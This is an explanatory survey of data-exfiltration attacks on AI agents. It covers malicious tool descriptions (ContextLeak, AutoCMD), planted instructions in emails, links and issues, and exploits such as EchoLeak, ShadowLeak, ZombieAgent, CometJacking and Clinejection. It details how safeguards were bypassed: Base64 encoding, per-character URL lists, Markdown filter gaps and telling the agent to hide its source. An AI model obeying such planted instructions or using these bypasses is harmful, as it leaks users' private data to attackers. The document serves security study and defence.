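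The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package and that it copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. To get these figures, Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and guessed how many emails each organisation sent. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, barely more than Koi's figure for one week. This casts doubt on Koi's suggestion that the package had become part of many developers' daily work.

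The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. Snyk, another security company, found that it was gone by 25 September, so the malicious code had been available for at most about eight days. Koi warned that copies people had already installed would keep sending emails to the developer.

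## How does private information leave in a tool call's arguments?

Suppose the mail assistant's owner has added a hotel-booking tool with four fields. Three of them are the city, the date and the number of guests. The fourth asks for "relevant context" that might help the hotel. The user asks for a room in Leeds on Thursday night. The assistant has just read an email from a hospital, so it knows why she is travelling, and it writes this call:

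```
book_hotel(city="Leeds", date="2026-10-15", guests=1,
           context="Guest has a biopsy on Friday at 9. Her employer does not know.")
```

The hotel doesn't need this information to book a room. The booking succeeds and the assistant tells the user she has a room, but the hotel now has a record of her biopsy.

If the hotel is honest, the model has just shared more than it needed to. But the tool may belong to an attacker who added the fourth field to collect whatever the model put in it. An attacker who doesn't own a tool can instead plant an instruction in an email, so that the agent sends the same details through a legitimate tool such as `send_email`.

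### Disclosure without an attacker

Models often put unnecessary private information into a tool call even when nobody is trying to trick them. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested three production models on 20 realistic tasks. Under an ordinary prompt, 81 to 88% of the tool calls contained at least one private detail that the tool did not need. In a task about the weather for a cardiology appointment, the weather service needed only the city but received a full street address and a note about the appointment.

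Instructing the models to protect the user's privacy reduced the problem, but even GPT-4o, which did best, included unnecessary details in more than a third of its calls. Twenty tasks are too few to show how often this happens in everyday use, and some cases are debatable. For example, all three models named couples counselling in the title of a calendar event, which may be what the user wants if nobody else can see the calendar.

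Agents that browse the web can also reveal private information through their clicks. *SPILLage* (2026) distinguishes details that an agent types into a page from details that a website can infer from the agent's clicks, filters and form choices. For example, an agent that ticks "wheelchair access" on a hotel site discloses something about the user.

### Fields that invite disclosure

An attacker who owns a tool can collect private information by naming the tool's fields after it. The security company HiddenLayer took a tool that adds two numbers and gave it extra fields named after the information the company wanted. Models filled them with system prompts, conversation history, the results of earlier tool calls and their written reasoning, even though the tool's code didn't use the fields. McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), who work for the company, used the same technique on models from OpenAI,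 Alibaba and DeepSeek, and on Cursor and the desktop applications of Claude and ChatGPT.

A malicious tool can collect conversations selectively. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a tool that behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in the conversation. The tool's description instructs the model to forward the conversation only after that happens. The attacker can choose a phrase or pattern that tends to accompany valuable data, such as a password for a software service.

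### ContextLeak

These demonstrations show what a tool can collect, but an attacker also needs the agent to choose the tool. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the theft into three steps. The agent must choose the malicious tool, the model must write the private context into the arguments, and the tool's code must send the arguments to the attacker. Attacks such as ToolHijacker aim only at the first step, but a tool usually doesn't receive the conversation unless the model puts it into an argument.

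ContextLeak trains a language model to write a tool name and description that accomplish the first two steps. The description presents the tool as the normal starting point for a class of tasks, such as anything involving email, and the private context as something the tool needs to work correctly. It contains no explicit instruction for the agent to hand anything over.

The attacker practises on their own copy of the agent with 800 simulated users. Each has a request, three rounds of invented conversation and three to five honest tools. In every round of training, the model writes 512 candidates, and each one gets a score from a trial with one simulated user. If C is the context the attacker wants and A is the argument the agent wrote, the score is:

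```
R = 0                                     if the agent does not call the tool
R = 1 + 0.5 · similarity + 0.5 · length   if it does

similarity = 1 − Lev(C, A) / max(|C|, |A|)
length     = exp(−3 · ||C| − |A|| / |A|)
```

Lev(C, A) is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Suppose the conversation has 100 words and the agent copies 80 of them in order. The similarity is 0.8, the length term is 0.47, and the score is about 1.64. A perfect copy scores 2. The score includes a point for the tool being called, so training can reward a description that gets the agent to call the tool even if the argument is still useless.

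Jia and colleagues tested the attack on new users with different requests, conversations and tools. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of users whose agent chose the malicious tool. The second figure covers only those users and measures how much of the target the argument contained. It is the similarity defined above for the prompt and the conversation, and the share of tool names leaked for the list of tools.

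| Attack and agent's model | User's prompt | Conversation history | List of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker, Qwen3-8B | 85%, 0.74 | 83%, 0.54 | 69%, 0.29 |
| ContextLeak, Qwen3-8B | 92%, 0.99 | 89%, 0.85 | 86%, 0.65 |
| ContextLeak, GPT-4.1 | 60%, 0.98 | 65%, 0.90 | 56%, 0.87 |
| ContextLeak, GPT-5-mini | 81%, 0.91 | 65%, 0.94 | 66%, 0.92 |
| ContextLeak, GPT-5.1 | 71%, 0.95 | 67%, 0.91 | 85%, 0.84 |

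The descriptions transferred well to OpenAI's models, although the training used only Qwen3-8B. The figures for the user's prompt are the least worrying, since many legitimate tools also need the user's request. Even a crude handwritten payload achieved a similarity of 0.84 for the prompt in the 14% of cases where the agent chose the tool. Conversation history is more private and harder to obtain, and ContextLeak had a larger advantage over the other attacks in extracting it.

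In these tests the malicious tool was already in the agent's list, so a retriever didn't have to select it. It was also usually the first and only tool the agent called. The mail assistant would therefore have leaked the user's request and earlier conversation, but not her emails, which it would not have read yet.

A more realistic test used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jia and colleagues trained the attack on another open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and placed each of 100 malicious tools in a set of 20. Claude Code chose the malicious tool in 22 of the 100 tests, and in those cases the similarity was 0.77. They suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more closely. The 22% selection rate doesn't fit that pattern, although the larger set of tools may have lowered it.

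### Commands fitted to earlier tools

An attacker who controls a tool can also use it to request data that other tools handled earlier in the same task. *Mimicking the Familiar* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a user planning a trip who gives an agent separate logins for a hotel site and an airline. The agent books the hotel and then calls the flight tool, which should receive only the airline login. But an attacker controls the flight tool and uses its result to ask the agent to call the tool again with the hotel login.

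Earlier attacks, including ToolCommander, used the same command for every task. A model may recognise a blunt request for another tool's data, and the attacker usually doesn't know which tools the agent has already used. AutoCMD, an attack by Jiang and colleagues, tailors the command to a guess about which tools those are. For example, people who book flights often book hotels too, and both bookings need a login, so the attacker can request a username and password as if they were ordinary parameters of the flight tool.

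Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model, T5, to write data-stealing commands using information about only the malicious tool. They built the training cases from recorded tasks in which they could see every tool. For each pair of an earlier and a later tool, GPT-4o wrote three commands for stealing the earlier tool's data. The researchers tried the commands by hand, and GPT-4o then noted what the two tools had in common and which kind of command worked.

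Reinforcement learning then improved the commands. The reward rose if the command obtained the data and if the steps shown to the user stayed the same. It fell if the wording was strongly positive or negative, because the researchers had noticed that models were more likely to obey neutral commands.

The tests of AutoCMD covered three systems it had trained on and three it had not. The table compares the average results of a fixed command and AutoCMD across thefts of the earlier tool's inputs and outputs. An attack counts as exposed if the agent stops early or the later tool calls change.

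| System | Data stolen, fixed → AutoCMD | Attack exposed, fixed → AutoCMD |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 57.2% → 73.3% | 54.0% → 41.8% |
| ToolEyes | 78.0% → 83.4% | 96.8% → 27.1% |
| AutoGen | 93.6% → 95.1% | 89.1% → 46.6% |
| LangChain (new) | 79.8% → 84.0% | 54.3% → 3.2% |
| KwaiAgents (new) | 63.8% → 93.6% | 63.8% → 20.2% |
| QwenAgent (new) | 74.5% → 89.4% | 58.5% → 12.8% |

On ToolEyes, AutoGen and LangChain, the fixed command stole the data almost as often as AutoCMD did, and the main improvement was in concealment.

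Jiang and colleagues' main result is a combined success rate, which they define as the share of attacks that stole the data without being exposed. On the three training systems, AutoCMD beat the best alternative by 13.2 to 34.7 percentage points on this measure. However, some of the combined rates are impossible under that definition. On AutoGen, 46.6% of AutoCMD's attacks were exposed, so at most 53.4% could have stolen the data unexposed, yet the reported rate is 88.2%. The separate rates in the table are therefore easier to interpret, if they are correct.

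The results for the three new systems cover only cases where the system had retrieved the malicious tool. Of the failed thefts, 95% involved rarely used malicious tools, for which the collected cases were little help. This supports the idea that AutoCMD works by learning which tools people tend to use together.

### Sending data through an honest tool

An attacker who has no tool of their own needs a legitimate one that can send data out. *Imprompter* used an image URL. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) used email in AgentDojo's simulated bank, where an agent reads account data while it pays bills or answers questions. The attack planted a note, written as if by the user, with an instruction to email some of that data to the attacker before finishing the task.

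The tests combined 16 banking tasks with four versions of the note, each asking for different data, and covered six models released between 2023 and 2025. On average, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time on most models and 40% on Llama 4, but the rate varied widely with the data requested. When the note asked for ordinary details such as the account balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of the tasks. When it asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time.

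This protection weakened when the attack asked for other details along with the password. With one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in three of the 16 tasks and Llama 4 in two. With two other details, four of the six models leaked it at least once. But agents often sent the harmless-looking details and withheld the password. Alizadeh and colleagues think the models withheld it because of their safety training. If so, that training protects data that sound secret better than data that are merely private.

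The attack's success also depended on the user's task. Alizadeh and colleagues added 32 tasks and tested all 48 on GPT-4o, where the overall success rate was 11.4%. The attack succeeded most often when the user had asked for account information or a change to their profile, and less often when they had asked for a payment. This fits Rashidi's suggestion that a planted request works better when it resembles the user's task.

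Some of the reported leaks might not have reached an attacker. The scoring code for an extended version of the test counts a detail as leaked if it appears in the agent's output or in the log of the relevant tool. An agent that only told the user her own balance could therefore count as having leaked it.

### A false requirement

An attacker can also get an agent to add private data to a call the user wanted, without changing the tool or the recipient. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harmless job of drafting a product offer. The context contained a privacy policy and an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. In most sessions, it also contained a memo from an untrusted source claiming that the offer needed these details, for example to pass a compliance check.

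The study tested five models from DeepSeek and Anthropic under every combination of six pressure levels and four privacy policies, in 120 sessions. A session counted as a leak if the arguments contained an exact copy of at least one of the four details.

| Privacy policy shown to the model | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 |
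| Do not send them, whatever a memo says | 8 of 30 |

The strictest policy stopped all leaks from both DeepSeek models, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Agents that leaked anything leaked an average of 3.25 of the four details.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked most often, in 75% of its sessions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 least often, in 21%. However, Dong and colleagues counted 10 of Haiku's 24 responses as sessions without a leak because they could not extract any arguments from them. In the first row of the table, unlike the others, the model had no visible rule to break. The required format included fields for all four details, so the model had an obvious place to put them even without a memo.

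All 120 sessions used the same task, and each combination of model, pressure and policy occurred only once. The researchers captured the arguments on their own computer, so no data left it. In a real attack of this kind, the data would go to the tool's owner, and the attacker would benefit only if they could read what the owner received.

### Why these calls are hard to detect

The runtime can check that a call has the right format and that the agent has permission to use the tool. The hotel booking passes both checks. The mistake is that the biopsy has nothing to do with booking a room, and the same sentence would be perfectly appropriate in an email to the user's doctor. Dong and colleagues express this as a rule with five variables:

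```
violation = d is in the context
            and d appears in field f
            and not allow(s, d, p, r, f)
```

Here d is the piece of data, s its source, p the purpose of the call, r the recipient and f the field. Ordinary tool permissions cover little more than the recipient. Applying the full rule requires a person to decide in advance what each piece of data may be used for, or a program to work it out from the user's request.

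Checking a tool's description before installation doesn't help much if the description sounds reasonable. Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 descriptions generated by ContextLeak and 200 honest ones. The detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions. They look for injected commands or suspicious language, and a description stating that the tool needs the full conversation to give accurate answers contains neither.

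The text an agent writes outside the call is also an unreliable sign of a leak. In Dong and colleagues' tests, some models wrote that they were making an exception to the privacy policy, but the two DeepSeek models leaked data in 26 sessions without any such statement.

The most direct way to look for a leak is to check the arguments themselves. Jiang and colleagues checked for arguments that contained more than the tool needed. This reduced the rate at which AutoCMD stole earlier tools' outputs from 73 to 66% on ToolBench, from 86 to 56% on ToolEyes and from 96 to 82% on AutoGen. Jia and colleagues point out that a stricter check would also block useful calls, because legitimate tools often need context. For example, the hotel might need to know that a guest will arrive late or can't climb stairs.

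Dong and colleagues wrote a monitor that compares each argument with a list of protected values before the runtime executes the call. In a replay of 12 recorded sessions, it blocked all 21 forbidden calls and let through the three permitted ones. But it recognises only exact copies of those values and a few conversions registered in advance, so it would miss a biopsy described as "a small procedure".

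Some arguments reveal private data without stating it. If an agent offers a luxury product only to customers with high incomes, the seller can infer roughly what a customer earns from the choice of product. Dong and colleagues tested this with the two DeepSeek models. The models chose the standard product in all 60 calls where the policy prohibited using the customer's income, and matched the product to the income in all 30 calls where the policy allowed it.

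## Which assistants and browsers have been attacked, and what was taken?

Security researchers have made commercial assistants leak emails, calendar entries, personal details and chat histories. The table lists six well-documented demonstrations.

| Attack and date | Product | How the instruction got in | How the data got out | Data at risk | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Imprompter*, 2024 | LeChat | Prompt the user pasted | Address of a picture | Personal details in the chat | Stopped displaying outside pictures |
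| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Address of a picture | Anything in Copilot's context | Fixed in May 2025 |
| CometJacking, reported to Perplexity in August 2025 | Comet browser | Link the user clicked | Python code | Emails and calendar invitations | Rated the report "Not Applicable" |
| ShadowLeak, September 2025 | ChatGPT's Deep Research | Email | Web address the agent opened | Personal details in the inbox | Fixed in August 2025 |
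| ZombieAgent, January 2026 | ChatGPT with connected apps | Email or shared file | Many fixed web addresses | Inbox, memories and chats | Fixed in December 2025 |
| "Coerced insider", September 2026 | ChatGPT with Gmail connected | Pasted prompt, shared conversation or custom GPT | Storage that several accounts could reach | Emails | Shut down the storage |

Much of the researchers' work went into getting the data out, because the vendors had already blocked the simplest routes.

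### EchoLeak: one email to a Copilot user

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. An outsider can't ask it questions but can email an employee whose messages it reads. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, then part of Aim Security, used a single email to get private data out of Copilot.

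The researchers call the attack zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. But the victim must ask Copilot a question, and Copilot must find the attacker's email while looking for the answer. Ravia assumes that Copilot's search works like the retrievers that shortlist tools, by favouring texts whose meaning is close to the question. An email about one subject would then seldom come up, so the researchers wrote a long email with many sections. Each section began as a guide to a different topic, such as leave of absence or the onboarding of new employees, and then repeated the same instructions. If the search splits long emails into pieces, each piece can match a different set of questions. In the tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

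The researchers also considered sending many copies of the instructions, each with random characters changed. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, which convert text into vectors, such changes lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, although the copy should still be readable to a language model. The copies would therefore match a wider range of questions. But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't choose copies that covered the range well.

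Microsoft ran a classifier over incoming text to catch injected instructions. The researchers addressed their instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through. Office email is full of requests from one person to another, so a classifier strict enough to block this email would probably block many harmless ones too.

The instructions were to write an answer containing a link to the attacker's server, with the most sensitive information in Copilot's context attached to the address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but only if they were in the usual Markdown notation. Its filter missed another Markdown form, which puts a label in the sentence and the address on a separate line. The victim would still have had to click such a link, but the same notation works for pictures, which a browser fetches automatically.

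The browser still blocked the picture, because Copilot's page allowed pictures only from a list of approved domains, many of them Microsoft's own. The researchers searched these domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. SharePoint had one, but the victim would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Microsoft Teams did not require this. The browser requested the picture from Teams, which forwarded the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker's server.

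The email also contained a request never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. The result could look to the employee like an answer with a broken picture.

Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products, and Mistral had closed a similar leak in LeChat the year before. Ravia therefore overstates EchoLeak's novelty in describing it as the first practical attack on an application built on a language model, as do Reddy and Gujral (2025), who write in *EchoLeak* that such attacks had been "largely considered theoretical" before it. EchoLeak was more serious than the LeChat attack because the victim didn't have to paste anything and it got past four safeguards in a widely used office product.

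Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now removes the kind of pictures and links it had previously overlooked from outside content, and reportedly lets companies keep outside email away from Copilot in some situations. Keeping outside email away would also stop many other attacks, but Copilot would then miss useful information in emails from customers and suppliers.

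### ShadowLeak: OpenAI's servers send the data

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which the agent itself opened the attacker's address, as the mail assistant could do with `open_url`. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company could not monitor or block it as it could a request from an employee's browser.

The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for 5 to 30 minutes before writing a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. In the test, the inbox contained a genuine email with an employee's name and home address, and an email from the attacker about a supposed restructuring. An attacker can hide instructions for the agent in such an email by making the text tiny or white on a white background. The user then asked Deep Research to review the day's emails and check every source on the onboarding of a new employee.

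Radware's early attempts failed. The agent refused a plain instruction to send the details to an outside address, and refused several versions that presented this as the user's own request. It treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched the web for it instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools and learned of `browser.open`, which requests an address directly. The agent also displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped them see where each attempt went wrong.

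Naming the tool in the email worked some of the time. The researchers had more success when they added an order to keep trying and blamed the failures on a poor connection, but the agent sometimes opened the address without the personal details. They solved this by telling the agent to convert the details to Base64, supposedly to protect them. Base64 rewrites data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, which anyone can convert back. Radware inferred, without access to OpenAI's code, that the model did the conversion first, so the software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string.

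Radware reports a 100% success rate for the final version in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. The test also favored the attacker, because the user had asked about new employees and told the agent to check every source, and the malicious email offered a source about employees. The attack might succeed less often if the email's request were unrelated to the user's task, as Rashidi's experiments suggest.

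Radware reported the attack to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and confirmed the fix on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced the attack on 18 September.

### ZombieAgent: one address for each character

OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open URLs only exactly as it had received them. *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026) explains that the model could no longer add words or parameters to a URL or insert the user's data. This blocked ShadowLeak, which had put the employee's name and home address into a single URL.

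Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company got round the new rule. The attacker's email now contained a list of complete web addresses, one for each letter, one for each digit and one for the space. ChatGPT found the private data, converted it to lower case and opened the addresses that spelled it out. To send "ben 42", for example, it would open the addresses for b, e, n, the space, 4 and 2. ChatGPT opened each address exactly as the attacker had written it, so it never broke the rule. The attacker could read the data from the order of the requests.

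The price was a much lower capacity. With N addresses to choose from, each opening can carry at most log₂ N bits of information:

```
symbols:            26 letters + 10 digits + 1 space = 37
bits per opening:   log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2
20 characters:      20 openings, or about 104 bits
```

ShadowLeak could send 20 characters in one opening. An attacker can recover some of that speed with a longer list. If each address stands for a pair of characters, the list has 37 × 37 = 1,369 entries, and 20 characters need only ten openings. A shorter list slows the theft but doesn't prevent it. With two addresses, each opening carries one bit, so the same 20 characters would take about 105 openings. The data leaks through the choice of address, so a ban on changing addresses can't stop the leak if the agent can still choose among several that the attacker supplied.

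Requests don't always arrive in order, and a swapped pair would garble the text, so Radware also numbered the addresses by position. An "a" in the first place had a different address from an "a" in the second. A block of ten characters takes 260 addresses for the letters and 100 for the digits, plus ten more if the text contains spaces. The server can then put the characters in order, and a request that arrives twice doesn't change the text.

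The basic list is good enough for names, account numbers and street addresses. It loses capital letters and punctuation, so a typical password or an email address would need a longer list. A run of 20 almost identical requests is also more conspicuous than a single one, at least to a vendor that looks for such patterns.

### Memory and spread

Theft by email happens when the user asks ChatGPT to do something with their inbox. Radware also looked for a way to make ChatGPT steal data in every later conversation. This required getting instructions into its memory, the notes it keeps about a user between chats.

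OpenAI had taken precautions against this. Once ChatGPT had used a connected app such as Gmail, it could not use its memory in the same chat. It also refused to open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. But it could still read its memory first and use Gmail afterwards. Radware put the instructions into a file, which the victim had to share with ChatGPT once. ChatGPT then saved two rules to its memory. One was to find an email with a certain subject and carry out the instructions in it whenever the user sent a message. The other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The web addresses could be in the email, so they didn't need to be in memory.

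From then on, ChatGPT carried out the theft before it answered each message, even in a new chat. In another test, which didn't require sending any data to the attacker, the researchers altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, and this led it to give harmful advice.

To make the attack spread, Radware's researchers had ChatGPT collect email addresses from the inbox and send them to a server, which could then email the same instructions to each address. The victim's assistant doesn't need permission to send email, because the attacker's server sends the messages. In the worm that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, the assistant forwarded the message itself.

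Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, which receives such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* describes the fix as a limit on opening links from emails, with some exceptions.

The new rule depends on where an address came from, while the old one depended on whether the model had changed it. The new rule fits the problem better because every address on the attacker's list comes from the attacker, even if the model copies it exactly. Radware had also used instructions in a shared file to make ChatGPT leak data through OpenAI's servers, and a rule that covered only emails would not stop that attack.

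Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes further flaws in ChatGPT that exposed users' memories and chat histories. In some of its scenarios, the victim only had to ask ChatGPT a question.

### Comet: a link and a calendar invitation

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, has a built-in assistant that users can connect to their email and calendar. The security company LayerX found that an attacker could take data from both if the user clicked one link. The attack became known as CometJacking.

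Perplexity lets a web address include a question, and opening the address starts a conversation with that question. LayerX put instructions for the assistant in such an address. Another parameter in the address was supposed to name a collection of sources. In LayerX's tests, any value Perplexity didn't recognise made the assistant consult its memory of the user instead of searching the web.

This attack targets the user's task T, not a tool result. The attacker's text comes from a link, but only the browser could detect that. The model receives the text where the user's own question would be, so even if it was trained to ignore instructions in web pages and emails, it would have no reason to ignore this text.

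Perplexity had safeguards against sending sensitive data directly. LayerX got past them the same way Radware did with ChatGPT, by having the assistant convert the data to Base64. The assistant then wrote and ran a short Python program that sent the result to LayerX's server. LayerX used one link to copy the messages in a connected email account and another to take the user's calendar invitations. It suggests an attacker could also have the assistant send emails or search company files, but it describes tests of only the two thefts and gives no success rates.

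LayerX reported the problem on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That reply is hard to reconcile with the two demonstrations, unless Perplexity couldn't reproduce them. LayerX doesn't mention a fix.

Perplexity did respond to a later attack on its Comet browser, by the security company Zenity. VPN Central's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* describes the attack, which began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation, instructions in it could lead the browser to open files on the user's computer and leak their contents. Perplexity blocked the assistant from opening local files. Zenity found a way around the block, and Perplexity issued a second patch.

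A browser assistant can also reach whatever the user has left open. Zenity warned that the damage would be greater if the password manager 1Password was unlocked in the same browser. 1Password advised its users to turn off automatic sign-in and to have the extension ask before filling in a password. These settings reduce what a deceived assistant can take, though they don't make it harder to deceive.

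### ChatGPT's shared package store

Researchers at the security company Check Point twice found a way to get data out of the containers where OpenAI runs the code that ChatGPT writes. These containers are small computing environments meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet, which should prevent a planted instruction from causing a data leak.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel*, from March 2026, describes an attack in which every message could leak after the user pasted a single malicious prompt into a chat. The attacker could choose what to take, including the user's own words, text from uploaded files, or ChatGPT's conclusions. A summary or medical assessment may be worth more to a thief than the documents behind it, and is shorter to send.

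The second finding, which Check Point called the "coerced insider", came out on 8 September 2026. OpenAI let the containers fetch software packages from an internal store. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, containers could also attach notes to items in the store, and one account's container could read notes written by another's. Data too long for one note could be split across several. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* adds that the container's normal credentials were enough to write the notes.

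In Check Point's demonstration, the attack went like this:

1. The attacker gets an instruction into the victim's chat, for example in a prompt that the victim copies or a conversation that someone shares with them. The instruction is to check the store for tasks while answering.
2. From their own ChatGPT account, the attacker writes a task into the store, such as reading the victim's email.
3. The victim asks an ordinary question. ChatGPT answers it, and in the same turn it reads the task, fetches the emails from the connected Gmail account and writes them into the store.
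4. The attacker's account reads them there.

The first instruction doesn't have to mention Gmail or any private data, because the real task arrives later through a channel the user never sees. The attacker can read the first result and then write another task. No data goes to an outside address, so the limits OpenAI placed on web addresses after ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent didn't stop this attack.

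The victim did get one sign of the theft. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that a small label, "Talked to Gmail", appeared with the answer. By then ChatGPT had already read the emails, so it was too late for the victim to prevent the theft. A user who had asked about something unrelated to email might still have found the label odd.

The attack worked only if the victim brought the planted instruction into their own chat, and ChatGPT could take only data from sources the victim had connected. Some headlines left out these limits, which meant an attacker couldn't pick any ChatGPT user and read their email. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, by contrast, required the victim only to ask an ordinary question about their work.

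OpenAI ended this attack by shutting down the store that the researchers had used. A service had let its users write where they should only have been able to read, an ordinary mistake that developers know how to fix. The fix doesn't change how the model treats planted instructions, and Check Point warns that other assistants with access to private data and shared services may have similar gaps.

### Is there evidence of real victims?

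The finders' accounts of these attacks mention no victims outside tests. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Reddy and Gujral also report no sign that anyone had used it. Microsoft was in a good position to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, but it also had an interest in reporting that no customers were affected.

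One source claims real thefts. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before OpenAI's fix. A language model wrote this summary, according to the entry. Radware, which discovered the attack, describes only its own demonstrations. The summary probably misreports these as real thefts, so it is poor evidence that there were victims.

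The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none. In ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, the data left from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer could not see it. In EchoLeak, the employee saw at most a broken image. Someone who learned that a criminal had their address would have little reason to suspect that an inbox summary had leaked it. OpenAI would have records of the web addresses its agents opened, but neither of Radware's accounts mentions anyone searching those records for earlier attacks.

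Radware, LayerX and Aim Security sell protection against the kinds of attack they reported, and Radware and Aim Security advertise theirs on the pages that describe the attacks. Their commercial interest is a reason to doubt phrases such as "complete compromise", but less of a reason to doubt that the attacks worked. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their products in response, and Bugcrowd independently reproduced ZombieAgent. CometJacking has the least outside support, since Perplexity rejected the report.

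People other than researchers also plant instructions for agents. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint reported ten payloads on live web pages. A payload shows that someone wanted to steer an agent, but it causes harm only if an agent reads the page and follows the instructions. An investigator would need a record of the agent's run containing both the planted text and the subsequent tool call to confirm a victim. The malicious Postmark server is better evidence of real theft because it didn't depend on a model following planted instructions.

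## How have coding agents been made to run an attacker's commands?

At least one attack that probably began with planted text has reached real users. In February 2026, someone published an altered version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times. The attacker had apparently stolen the publishing token by exploiting another agent, which sorted the project's bug reports.

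A coding agent reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to build and test it. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, since anyone with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub can file an issue, which is a bug report or request. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) points out that the agents reading these issues often hold access tokens that let them change the project. Developers' own computers are also valuable targets. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* lists source code, open login sessions and cloud credentials among the things an attacker would find there.

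The mail assistant has a separate tool for each action, so an attacker can only misuse the four it has. A coding agent usually has a shell tool, which takes a whole command as its argument. This harmless call runs a project's tests:

```
run_command(command="npm test")
```

The same tool could delete files or download and start a program, so a runtime that checks only the tool's name controls very little. Runtimes therefore ask the user to approve commands, keep lists of allowed commands, or run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access. Attackers have bypassed these controls with allowed commands that did something unexpected, commands that users approved without understanding, and edits to files that determine what the agent may do next.

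### From an issue title to a published program

In December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent that sorted new issues. It was Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.5, and it started automatically whenever someone opened an issue. Adnan Khan, a security researcher who publishes as adnanthekhan, explains in *Clinejection* how one issue could make this agent run an attacker's code:

1. The attacker opens an issue with an instruction in its title to install a helper package.
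2. GitHub's automation copies the title into the agent's prompt.
3. The model writes a call to its shell tool that installs the package with npm's installer. The address names Cline's own project but leads to an altered copy.
4. Before installing the package, npm runs a script that comes with it.
5. The script does what the attacker wants on the computer where the agent is running.

The model never reads the script, so it can't notice anything wrong with it. No person had to approve the command either, because Cline's settings gave the agent a shell and let any GitHub user trigger it. The title also appeared in the same message as the maintainers' instructions, without the separate label that a tool result gets. Claude ran the command in all of Khan's tests on a copy of the project, though he doesn't say how many there were.

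The agent's job had few secrets worth stealing, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would load the altered files, allowing the attacker to steal its publishing tokens, which could also publish Cline's regular versions.

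Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and described it publicly on 9 February, after several attempts to reach Cline. Cline removed the agent the same day, stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs and replaced its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a personal agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the exposed token.

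The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Its title overstates what is known, because one machine can account for several downloads. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. The same script could have installed malware instead.

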